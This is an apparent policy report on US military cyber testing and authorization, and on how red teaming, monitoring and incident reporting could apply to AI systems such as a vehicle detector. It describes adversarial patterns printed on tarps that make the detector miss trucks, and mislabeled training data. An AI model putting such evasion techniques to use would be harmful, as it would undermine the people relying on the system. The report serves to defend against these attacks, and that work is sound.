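Many program officials also doubted that they had a problem. Some told GAO their systems were secure although nobody had tested them, and pointed to the security controls they had installed, which are safeguards such as firewalls and password rules. Others had seen test results but considered them unrealistic because the testers had received design information and access that an enemy wouldn't have. Testers and officials from the National Security Agency replied that real attackers have far more time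 and money, and that the extra information lets a short test stand in for a long campaign.

The program officials had a point, because an enemy may be less likely to find a fault that testers found using the design documents. But the fault still exists, and an office that dismisses the whole result gives up the chance to fix it.

### Contracts without cyber requirements

Three years later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) reported that programs had better access to experts and more guidance. The programs GAO examined had also done or planned more cyber testing during development than earlier programs had.

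According to the trade newspaper Defense Daily, the five programs GAO examined were a radar, a jamming-resistant system, a ship, a ground vehicle and a missile. Three had no cyber requirements when the government awarded the contract, and officials later modified three contracts to add some. None of the contracts included criteria for deciding whether the contractor had met the cyber requirements.

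Contractors told GAO that requests for proposals often contained generic phrases such as "be cyber resilient", which didn't tell them what to design, according to HSToday. For the mast camera, a usable requirement might be "After a software failure, the camera shall restore the crew's picture within two minutes, in each of ten trials." A contractor can price that requirement and a tester can check it, so the two sides are less likely to disagree, after the money is spent, about what was required.

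Contractors are responsible only for what the contract contains. In GAO's *Protecting Military Weapon Systems from Cyberattacks* (2021), Bill Russell of GAO said that a program can't expect good cybersecurity if it doesn't get good cybersecurity requirements into the contract. Yet Nextgov's *Air Force Only Service to Develop Cybersecurity Requirements for Weapon Systems Contracts* (2021) reported that only the Air Force had guidance on how to write such requirements. GAO recommended more guidance. AI contracts had much the same gaps, and the services again waited for guidance.

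GAO's 2021 finding is about the amount of testing, and more tests don't necessarily mean fewer vulnerabilities. Showing whether weapons have become harder to break into would require comparing test results for older and newer systems. Outsiders can rarely do that, because the department usually classifies vulnerabilities in fielded weapons as Top Secret or higher, and DOT&E's unclassified annual reports are no longer on its website.

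### The six phases of cyber testing

The department published a guidebook on cyber testing in 2015. Its method has six phases, which appear in Pentagon slides published by CSIAC (2023), a department information center for cybersecurity. Phases 1 to 4 belong to developmental testing, and phases 5 and 6 to operational testing. For the scout vehicle's camera, they would work roughly like this:

| Phase | Purpose | What the program gets |
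|---|---|---|
| 1. Understand cybersecurity requirements | Work out what the mission, the likely threats and the rules demand | Requirements that testers can check, and a test plan |
| 2. Characterize the attack surface | Find every point where data enters or leaves, such as the video link and the maintenance port | A map of connections, including ones the designers overlooked |
| 3. Cooperative vulnerability identification | Find weaknesses while the design is still easy to change | A list of faults for engineers to fix |
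| 4. Adversarial cybersecurity developmental testing | See whether the remaining faults could disrupt the mission | Evidence on whether the camera is ready for operational testing |
| 5. Cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment | Examine the finished camera as a unit would really use it | A full account of the weaknesses that remain |
| 6. Adversarial assessment | See whether a crew can do its job while a red team acts as the enemy | A judgment on mission effects, and on how well people noticed and recovered |

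In a cooperative assessment, the program office gives the testers documents and access, and they try to find as many weaknesses as they can. DOT&E's *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2014) describes the purpose as getting a comprehensive picture of the system's cybersecurity "in a fully operational context". The results can also save the red team weeks of reconnaissance.

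In an adversarial assessment, a red team acts as a realistic enemy while evaluators observe how the attack affects the crew's ability to carry out its mission. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity OT&E Guidance* (2018) calls for the test to also include the people around the system, such as maintainers, network defenders and the help desk. Including them lets testers discover problems such as an alarm that everyone ignores.

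Programs need both assessments. A red team with a few days will use the easiest way in and leave most other faults undiscovered. A cooperative team might list 30 faults in the camera but be unable to tell whether a crew under pressure would notice that the picture had frozen.

A mission-based cyber risk assessment helps testers decide where to spend their time. Analysts first list what the crew must accomplish, then identify the functions and data that each task depends on and ask what would happen if someone cut off or altered them. They rank the risks by that consequence and the likelihood of an attack.

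Suppose analysts are worried about two weaknesses in the camera. An intruder could easily erase the maintenance log or, with more effort, delay the picture by 30 seconds without any visible sign. A truck moving at 40 kilometers an hour travels about 330 meters in 30 seconds, so with a delayed picture the crew would report vehicles in the wrong place. The mission-based ranking therefore puts the delay first, and a team with 41 hours would start there. A ranking based only on ease of attack would put the log first.

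The department has been replacing the six phases. The Defense Acquisition University (DAU) announced that a revised manual, due in spring 2024, would drop them in favor of a repeating cycle of planning, preparing, executing, evaluating and reporting. A cycle suits software that changes every month better than numbered phases do. A manual on cyber developmental testing came out in February 2026, according to CSIAC's *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart*. The operational assessments have lasted longer. OPTEVFOR's *Cyber Handbook* (2025), from the Navy's operational test force, still has separate sections on the cooperative and adversarial versions.

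DOT&E had already made some allowance for frequent updates in its 2014 procedures. At each delivery, the test organization was to review the changes along with earlier results and known vulnerabilities, then propose a suitable amount of testing. A new menu label might need no testing, while a new radio link could need a full adversarial assessment.

### How authorization became a checklist

Besides passing its tests, a system needs an authority to operate. Since 2014 the route to one has been the Risk Management Framework, which replaced an earlier certification process and applied the department's security controls more widely to weapons. It has six steps. For the camera, staff would:

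1. Categorize the system by how much harm would follow if someone read, altered or blocked its data.
2. Select security controls to match.
3. Put the controls in place.
4. Have assessors check them.
5. Ask the authorizing official to accept the remaining risk.
6. Monitor the controls while the camera is in service.

This is a sensible way to manage risk in principle, but counting controls is much easier than judging risk. If the camera needs 200 controls and has 190, the program can report that it is 95 percent complete, whether the missing ten concern training records or the link that steers the mast. A control can also be in place but useless. GAO described a system that correctly limited each user's access but left its internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password.

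In a Pentagon briefing on cyber testing, Standard (2021) reported that obtaining the authorization had become the focus of developmental test contracts. Such contracts give contractors good reason to produce the documents an assessor wants, but little reason to look for faults that would delay approval.

People also tended to treat the approval as the end of the work. Shery Thomas, a Navy technology official quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for 'Machine-Speed' Defense*, said the biggest hurdle was getting people to stop thinking in terms of a three-year approval process. A program that releases software every month would issue 36 versions in that time.

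The framework includes monitoring as its last step and lets programs tailor the controls, so none of this follows from its text. But tailoring takes judgment, and an office without a weapons cyber expert will find it safer to apply every control. Program officials told GAO that such experts have to understand cybersecurity, the acquisition process and the particular weapon, and that they are hard to hire.

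### Continuous authorization

Under continuous authorization, an official approves how a team builds, tests and monitors its software, and the team can then release new versions without a new approval for each one. The original approval lasts as long as the evidence stays within agreed limits.

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026, requires software on the department's systems to come with machine-readable evidence of what it contains, how the developers built it and how secure it is. Much of this evidence should come from automated tests that run with every code change. Authorizing officials are to accept standard evidence from other offices instead of repeating the assessment.

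Automated tools check only for problems that someone thought to include, so the instruction still requires periodic cyber tests by independent government testers. Teams must also record each finding, rank it with their other work and track it until they fix it. Under this rule, the office that had fixed only one of its 20 known faults would have had to track the other 19, but fixing them would still have required paying the contractor.

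The same instruction sets rules for developers who use AI to write software. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes these rules. The rules mainly concern AI as a programmer's tool, so they would apply to the camera's ordinary software even if the camera had no detector.

- Developers remain fully accountable for code that an AI tool writes or changes. The instruction classes such code as "unverified input", and it must go through the same reviews and security tests as code written by hand.
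- A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function that is critical to security or safety.
- Teams must record which models, versions and significant data sets they used to generate or test software. This record becomes part of the evidence package.
- Developers may not put nonpublic code or design documents into AI services that the department hasn't approved. For approved services, officials want contracts that keep government data and prompts out of the training of outside models.

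The instruction also requires the military services and agencies to set performance benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability, check them before deployment and monitor them in operation.

The rule on human review will be the hardest to carry out well. If an AI tool changes 2,000 lines of safety-critical code in a day and an engineer can carefully review 200 lines an hour, each day's changes take ten hours to review, and one engineer falls further behind every day. The program can hire more reviewers, slow the tool down or let the reviews become cursory. Cursory reviews would add no expense or delay at first, and the signature on one would look the same as the signature on a careful review.

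### The construct of September 2025

In September 2025 the Department of War announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, a successor to the Risk Management Framework. The department said the old framework relied too much on "static checklists and manual processes" and promised automated, continuous risk management. Katie Arrington, then acting chief information officer, called this a cultural shift.

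The construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. Its ten tenets include automation, a focus on the most critical controls, continuous monitoring, and the reuse of assessments across systems. In the build phase, a system reaches initial operating capability, meaning the first units can use it. Comprehensive testing comes in the test phase, before full operating capability. Read literally, that order would let some troops use a system before its main cyber tests, though testers might do substantial work earlier.

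*Defense Industry Welcomes Initial CSRMC Policy*, from AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, reports a friendly but cautious reception. The policy was two pages long and had typos. A government shutdown delayed the implementation plan and funding. Michael Smith of DigiCert, a security company, said that leaders always announce the end of checklists, but that people will return to them under any system of controls because they must prove they have completed each item.

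History supports Smith. The Risk Management Framework itself replaced a process that Standard described as a checklist. Magdalena LoGrande, an engineer at the defense contractor Sigma Defense, told AFCEA that the framework was already moving toward continuous monitoring and had lacked "teeth" and support from leaders. She wondered whether the new construct was just a change of name. (Several of the experts AFCEA quoted work for companies that sell security products, so they stand to gain from stricter enforcement.)

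CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025) still listed the old framework's instruction in November 2025, and CSIAC's log of changes up to August 3, 2026, records no replacement. The log isn't an official register, but a new governing instruction would probably appear in it. As of August, the construct appears to have been a direction for policy, with the older instruction still governing approvals. The September instruction gives continuous authorization more force. *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer who signed that instruction, replaced the White House's national cyber director in November, so someone else may have to finish the construct.

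### What drove the change

GAO didn't try to measure what caused the shift toward cyber testing, so any explanation rests largely on the order of events. The department changed its own rules first. In 2014 it issued the Risk Management Framework, and DOT&E told testers to treat cyber threats to major weapons as rigorously as other threats. In 2015 the department revised its requirements manual to say that weapons must be able to operate under cyberattack, and program offices could no longer argue that they had no requirement to test against.

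The department had already begun to require cyber testing when Congress ordered it, in section 1647 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2016, to evaluate the cyber vulnerabilities of every weapon system by the end of 2019. The law mattered mainly because it covered weapons already in service. The earlier requirements applied mostly to new programs, so an aircraft fielded in 2005 might never have had a cyber test without the law. But the evaluation was a one-time exercise, and in 2018 the department still had no permanent process for reassessing fielded weapons.

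Test teams were able to supply the evidence because they didn't work for the program offices, which had tried to avoid them. They had much less influence over whether program offices corrected faults, as the program that left 19 uncorrected shows. The new rules seem to have increased the number of tests faster than they changed what managers did with the results.

Public cyber failures probably had a limited role in starting the change. GAO illustrated its 2018 review with cases including researchers' remote takeover of a Jeep in 2015 and the theft of data on more than 145 million people from the credit company Equifax in 2017. Both happened after the department had begun changing its rules, though they may have helped keep leaders interested. The weapons' own failures were mostly secret. Officials who assessed weapons for the department weren't allowed to tell other programs about specific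 vulnerabilities, and experts told GAO that designers repeated flaws they had never heard about. GAO could publish a few anonymous details, such as a test team's message on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

Money seems to have hindered the work more than it drove it. Experienced testers left for private companies, where the best could earn more than $200,000 to $250,000 a year, according to a 2014 estimate, far above government pay. Adding security to a finished weapon costs more than designing it in, which discourages repairs to older systems. Chris Usserman of the security company Infoblox told AFCEA that extending the new construct to those systems would "come down to dollars". LoGrande suggested showing program managers pilot projects where better cybersecurity had saved money, because they have to weigh cybersecurity against the program's other needs.

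## Which cyber testing practices carry over to AI

DOT&E has tried to fit AI testing into the department's cyber procedures. In 2023, its chief learning and AI officer matched the steps of a planned AI test framework to those of the Risk Management Framework, the usual route to an authority to operate (Alexander, *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, 2023). Most of the steps correspond closely. For example, testers assess the AI system where cyber assessors would check controls, and an official then makes a formal decision. But cyber staff "select" controls where AI staff "design and develop", and cyber monitoring becomes "monitor and adapt". A likely reason is that a program can choose a firewall from a list of known safeguards but has to work out for itself how to stop a model from mistaking tractors for trucks.

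The comparison makes sense because cyber testers and AI testers both look for failures that no requirement mentions, in software that keeps changing after approval. Applied to the vehicle detector, eight cyber practices would look roughly like this:

| Cyber practice | What the AI version takes in | What people do | What the program gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early involvement of testers | The draft contract and the plan for collecting pictures | Testers ask for data access and built-in recording | A detector that testers can examine |
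| Requirements in the contract | The mission and the expected conditions | Officials write error rates, access and retraining into the terms | Duties the contractor can price and the government can enforce |
| Mission-based risk assessment | The crew's tasks, plus likely weather, traffic and enemy tricks | Analysts trace each kind of error to its effect on the mission | A ranked list of what to test first |
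| Cooperative testing | The model, its training pictures and their labels | Testers search for weaknesses with the developers' help | A list of faults and the conditions that trigger them |
| Adversarial testing by a red team | That list, plus intelligence about the enemy | The red team tries to fool the detector while a crew uses it | Evidence on whether crews notice and recover |
| Continuous monitoring | Field recordings and crew complaints | Staff check a sample against what was really there | An error rate for current conditions |
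| New approval after a change | The old and new versions and a record of the changes | Testers compare the versions and repeat trials | A decision on where crews may use the new one |
| Shared reporting of faults | Reports from crews, testers and contractors | One office sorts the reports and looks for patterns | Warnings for programs with similar models |

### What the department already does

Early involvement and contract requirements carry over almost unchanged. The department's advice on AI favors both, but few binding rules require them. AI also adds a reason to start early. At a June 2022 Air Force workshop, summarized in the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023), Dave Coppler of the 46th Test Squadron said testers can't tell what an algorithm is doing unless it contains "hooks", points where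 they can observe it. Chad Bieber of CDAO said engineers can't add hooks afterward because that might change how the software operates. Cyber testers can often attach monitoring equipment to a finished network, but testers of the detector might have only its boxes to study unless somebody asked for more before the contractor built it.

The workshop also suggested one reason testers arrive late. The Air Force's 47th Cyberspace Test Squadron, which looks for cyber weaknesses in weapons, works mainly for fees. Marshall Kendrick, from another Air Force test organization, said units like this need a contract before they can hire people and build tests. A program therefore has to pay testers before it has anything for them to test, and this cost doesn't depend on how open-minded its engineers are.

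The department has an established method for mission-based cyber assessment but has only begun to develop one for AI. In 2023 DOT&E planned a risk-based framework for AI and autonomy, to be tried first on an unmanned underwater vehicle. Two years later, four of the ten AI uses in GAO's survey still had no identified operational risks, so not all programs were doing this kind of analysis.

CDAO's laboratory tests resemble the cooperative stage. Jane Pinelis of CDAO told the workshop that testers examine a model using data withheld from the vendor. They measure its errors, how far a new picture is from anything in the training set, and how well the model handles natural disturbances. They also check whether it can detect and recover from an attack on the model or the computer it runs on. Testers then install the model in its host system, try it with people, and finally test it under operational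 conditions.

Red teaming for AI is less settled. In 2022 CDAO and DOT&E were working on a handbook for it. A year later Alexander still listed AI red team requirements among the things DOT&E had to define, and named adversarial AI as one of four pilot cases. Manual 5000.101 has since required attacks on the model during live-fire testing, but only some programs go through that testing. A program office with a camera on a mast could easily conclude that the rule didn't apply.

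The same manual requires plans for monitoring, and Congress has been funding a different kind of monitoring. The fiscal 2026 defense authorization act set up a demonstration of near-real-time monitoring on weapon platforms. A May 2026 draft of the next year's act, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would have added at least three platforms and continued the work through September 2028. The draft put this under "cyber hardening", so the tools presumably monitor the platform's computers. They might show that someone had altered the detector's files, but they couldn't show that the detector had begun missing trucks, because that requires knowing where the trucks were.

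Bieber described a more useful tool that was still an idea in 2022, a "suitcase" kit for testing AI where people use it. A scout unit could use the kit to check its detector during the first week in a new region.

### One weakness from discovery to approval

Suppose the enemy starts covering trucks with striped tarps. The following figures are invented to illustrate where the cyber procedure works for the detector and where it needs changing.

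Analysts begin with a mission-based assessment, but unlike their cyber counterparts, they must also count failures that involve no enemy action. Suppose that out of every 1,000 trucks, 400 appear in snow, which raises the detector's miss rate by 20 percentage points, and 50 carry tarps, which raise it by 70 points. Snow then causes 80 extra misses and tarps cause 35, so analysts who considered only attacks would overlook the larger source of misses. Tarps might still deserve priority, because the enemy can choose to cover the 50 trucks that matter most, while snow affects trucks regardless of their importance.

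In the next step, cooperative testing, the testers search the 60,000 training pictures and find that only 12 show a covered truck. Since they have the model, they can also search by computer for patterns that make its boxes disappear. They pass the most promising patterns to the red team.

The red team prints the patterns on real tarps, since a pattern that works on a computer may fail once the cloth folds or the light fades. It then drives trucks covered with the tarps past a scout crew 100 times. The detector draws boxes around 20 of the trucks, and the crew spots another 30 unaided, for a total of 50. In 100 more passes with the boxes switched off, the crew spots 65. The crew does better without the detector on these trucks, presumably because people search less carefully where no box appears. A laboratory test would have shown that the model missed 80 trucks, but not that it made the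 crew worse at spotting them.

A program office that finds a weak password can change it the same day. Here the quickest remedy is to tell crews to turn off the boxes wherever anyone has reported tarps. Meanwhile, the developers add 2,000 pictures of trucks under striped tarps and retrain the detector. The testers then repeat the tarp trial, along with several others:

| Result in 100 trials | Before retraining | After retraining |
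|---|---|---|
| Uncovered trucks found | 92 | 91 |
| Trucks under striped tarps found | 20 | 85 |
| Trucks under other tarps found | 25 | 40 |
| Farm trailers under tarps wrongly boxed | 2 | 14 |

If the testers had repeated only the trial that exposed the fault, they would have reported a success. But the enemy can switch to spotted tarps, and the model now treats a tarp as a sign of a truck, which endangers farmers. Conventional patches can also have side effects, but engineers can read a patch to see which functions it changes, whereas they have to test a retrained model to find its side effects.

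The retest therefore needs two additions that a cyber retest might not need. Testers have to try tarps the developers have never seen, or they will learn only that the model has memorized stripes. They also have to try harmless objects that look like the target. Suppose the developers retrain the detector a second time, with more patterns and many covered trailers, and it then finds 80 of 100 trucks under unfamiliar tarps and wrongly boxes 3 of 100 trailers.

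Then someone has to approve the new version. Under continuous authorization, the detector's team could run its automated checks on stored pictures, but the team would need a limit on how far the model's behavior may shift. A rule might require a live trial whenever the old and new versions disagree on more than 1 percent of stored pictures. An update that only changed the color of the boxes would pass without one, while the tarp retraining would probably need a live trial.

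The approval should state where crews may use the new version and which weaknesses the official has accepted, in this case 20 misses per 100 trucks under unfamiliar tarps. It should also have an expiry date, because the enemy may find a tarp that hides trucks better even if the software doesn't change.

It is less clear who should sign, because no existing signature clearly covers the risk of missing enemy trucks. At the workshop, Jacob Martinez of the 47th squadron said the end user ultimately takes on the risk and the responsibility. If he is right, the scout unit's commander should at least receive the red team's results before the vehicles leave.

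### Severity, acceptable performance and scarce testers

Cyber specialists share a public catalog of known software flaws, called the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, and rate their severity on a standard scale from 0 to 10. A catalog entry normally identifies a product and the affected versions, so a program office can check whether its software has the flaw.

The tarp weakness would make a poor entry because it depends on the pattern, the light and the training pictures. Another program's detector might not have it, even with an identical camera. The two detectors are more likely to share the weakness if both contractors started from the same pretrained model, but an office can check this only if it has a record of which model its contractor used. A single severity score would also be misleading, because missing one truck in five is a nuisance on a quiet supply road but could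 be a disaster at a bridge the enemy is about to cross.

Passing is also harder to define for AI. A red team either gets control of a weapon's computer or doesn't, though people can argue about how much the access matters. For AI, participants at the National Academies workshop left open the question "what is good enough?" Coppler suggested comparing a new system with what the unit already has. The trial with the boxes off does this, and it costs little once the trucks and crew are at the range. Thomas Longstaff of the Software Engineering Institute, a research center, worried that testers who check only against requirements may reject systems with surprisingly better results. This is rarely a problem in cyber testing, where a fault seldom turns out to be an improvement.

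Much of this work needs people who know machine learning, security and weapons. Martinez said industry pays such people more than his squadron can. He proposed taking on interns, who bring the latest university training and stay for two or three years. He also estimated that the department takes two to three years to accept, fund and explore a new concept, so an intern who suggested a better way to test models might leave at about the time it was funded. Retraining existing staff will also take time. Retired general Jack Shanahan told the workshop that even the terms for basic measures of a model's accuracy were new to many Air Force testers.

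These were the views of individual participants in 2022, and the department has published a lot of guidance since. But hiring probably hasn't become easier, given the demand for AI specialists elsewhere.

### Reporting faults across the department

Secrecy kept weapons designers from learning about cyber flaws in one another's systems, and the same could easily happen in AI programs. When Shanahan asked about a database of AI mishaps, Pinelis replied that CDAO was setting up a repository for incidents, tools and data. But in May 2026, Brown (2026) wrote in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD*, an analysis from the law firm Wiley, that no federal program comprehensively monitored AI incidents, so the repository had evidently not filled that gap.

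Without a common record, even basic disputes are hard to settle. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* reports that Democratic lawmakers wrote to defense officials with concerns that the department had put adoption ahead of governance, and that this might have led to faulty AI-assisted operations. A count of incidents would help show whether they were right.

The House Armed Services Committee draft proposed such a record in section 1501, under the name "AI Incident and Vulnerability Reporting Program". The secretary of defense would name an official to receive reports, standardize them, look for recurring faults and issue alerts. The draft defined a "covered AI incident" as an event in which an AI system does any of the following:

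- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm
- operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits
- materially degrades performance in real or operationally representative conditions
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm

A "covered AI vulnerability" was an exploitable weakness or systemic problem that could, for example, materially affect the mission or create a safety risk.

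If the detector marked a tractor as a truck but nobody shot at it, the last item on the list would probably still cover the error. The safety standard's mishap reports leave out such near misses. A large rise in missed enemy trucks would count as degraded performance. The tarp weakness would count as a vulnerability as soon as the cooperative testers found it, even before the enemy had used it.

Brown calls the definitions "incredibly broad", with some reason. Because they include operationally representative conditions, a tester might have to report every field trial with seriously disappointing results. So many reports of routine failures could make it hard to find the few that other programs need to see. The official could avoid this by setting a threshold, but the draft doesn't provide one.

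The official would sort each report by whether it needed a local, program-level or department-wide response. For the two higher levels, the official would coordinate any retesting, repairs or limits on use. For a department-wide matter, the program would also need a written plan of correction, and someone would have to confirm that its measures "have been implemented before continued operational use". For AI, it would be better to require retesting to show that the measures work and cause no new harm, because a measure can be in place without working. The detector, for example, began boxing farm trailers after the developers had implemented the tarp retraining.

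An incident labeled department-wide stops the system until the corrections are in place, while one labeled program-level might not. Program managers with a delivery date to meet would therefore have good reason to argue for the program-level label.

Much of the design comes from cyber practice. The draft told the department to draw on existing safety reporting and vulnerability disclosure programs and to emphasize reporting without punishment. Service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors could report in good faith through a protected process. Brown points out that the protection is weaker than contractors may hope, because it bars adverse action only "on the basis of that report alone". A contracting officer who wanted to punish a company could probably find another reason to do so. Brown also expects that contractors may hesitate to share unfinished models with the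 government if every weakness becomes reportable.

Congress would receive an unclassified annual report, with an optional classified annex, from 2027 through 2031. It would give the number of incidents and vulnerabilities in each category, the main trends, and recommendations for testing and procurement. Outsiders have never had comparable figures for cyber faults in weapons. However, the section required individual reports to be "prompt" without setting a specific deadline, and it provided no staff or money.

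When the House Armed Services Committee approved its bill, the trade outlet MeriTalk listed the reporting program among the technology provisions. Twelve Democrats voted against the bill as a whole. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee, the House passed its version on July 22, 2026, and the negotiated text released on December 8 draws on both that version and the Senate committee's. It is unconfirmed whether the negotiators kept the program.

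### Other provisions on AI security and assessment

Congress treats AI partly as a cyber matter. The fiscal 2026 defense authorization act has a subtitle on AI within its title on cyberspace, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act, many of them meant to speed up adoption.

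Other provisions of the act, which deal with risk, require the department to develop a standardized framework for assessing the AI models it already uses and guidelines for buying future ones. The framework could eventually give testers the common measures they lack, if officials apply it to models inside vehicles and weapons as well as to chatbots. The act also created an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials to write policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI and reducing its risks.

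The negotiated act for fiscal 2027, posted by the U.S. House of Representatives, includes a pilot program on "automated data security posture management" for AI systems. Such tools typically identify where an organization keeps sensitive data, who can reach it and where it is exposed. The provision seems to come from an amendment for a three-year Army pilot in the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CITI En Bloc 1*. For the detector, such a tool might show that the training pictures are on a server where hundreds of people could alter them, but it wouldn't detect that an authorized worker had labeled 500 tractors as trucks.

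The act's test and evaluation repository may be less useful for sharing lessons than its name suggests. In the House committee's May draft, it was a directory of test facilities that listed their equipment and booking contacts but no test results, so a program could use it to find a snowy range for the detector but not to learn how another program's detector had performed there.

Three more provisions in the May draft are relevant to the comparison with cyber testing, though it is also unconfirmed whether the final act includes them. Section 1513 would have required the department to update its policy on autonomous weapons and on AI that supports or materially influences decisions about using force. The policy would probably cover the detector. It would need to include procedures for rapidly fielding a system after material changes to "software, models, data, or operational context". Including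 context is an important improvement on approval rules that apply only when the system changes, because the procedures would also cover moving an unchanged detector to a snowy region.

Section 1511 would have let programs use any of the department's main types of funds, within the law, at every stage of a software product's life. A program manager could then have paid for monthly checks on the detector without first working out whether they counted as development or maintenance.

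Other proposals were circulating at the same time. In June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced *S. 4656* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill on "secure and accountable use" of AI by the department. A bipartisan Senate bill followed in October and would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Contractors' reports would show how a commercial model behaves for its other customers, which a military program can't easily see for itself.

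### How AI testing could become another checklist

Section 1512 of the May draft would have made the 30-day deadline for new models a statutory objective. It covered central platforms that serve many parts of the department, so it would apply to a department-wide chatbot but not to the detector. CDAO would set up adversarial testing, supplier checks, and a registry of each model's versions, performance and security status. The framework would also have to comply with existing test rules, a safeguard that the January 2026 strategy didn't spell out.

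To save time, the framework would reuse evidence from earlier approvals and count protections that a system's host platform already provides. This is reasonable for a server, because if it is secure and unchanged, last month's inspection is still useful when a new model runs on it. But last month's results for the old model show much less about how the new one behaves. An office in a hurry could count both kinds of evidence together and report that the package was 95 percent complete.

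Red teaming could become a checklist too. After the tarp episode, the program would sensibly add striped tarps to its standard tests. A few years later it might have 200 such tests. Every new version of the model would pass nearly all of them, partly because developers had trained it on those tricks, but the enemy would use a trick that wasn't among the 200. A program can guard against this by reserving part of each red team's time for unlisted tricks, and by asking the team to report how many trucks the crew missed as well as how many tests the model passed.
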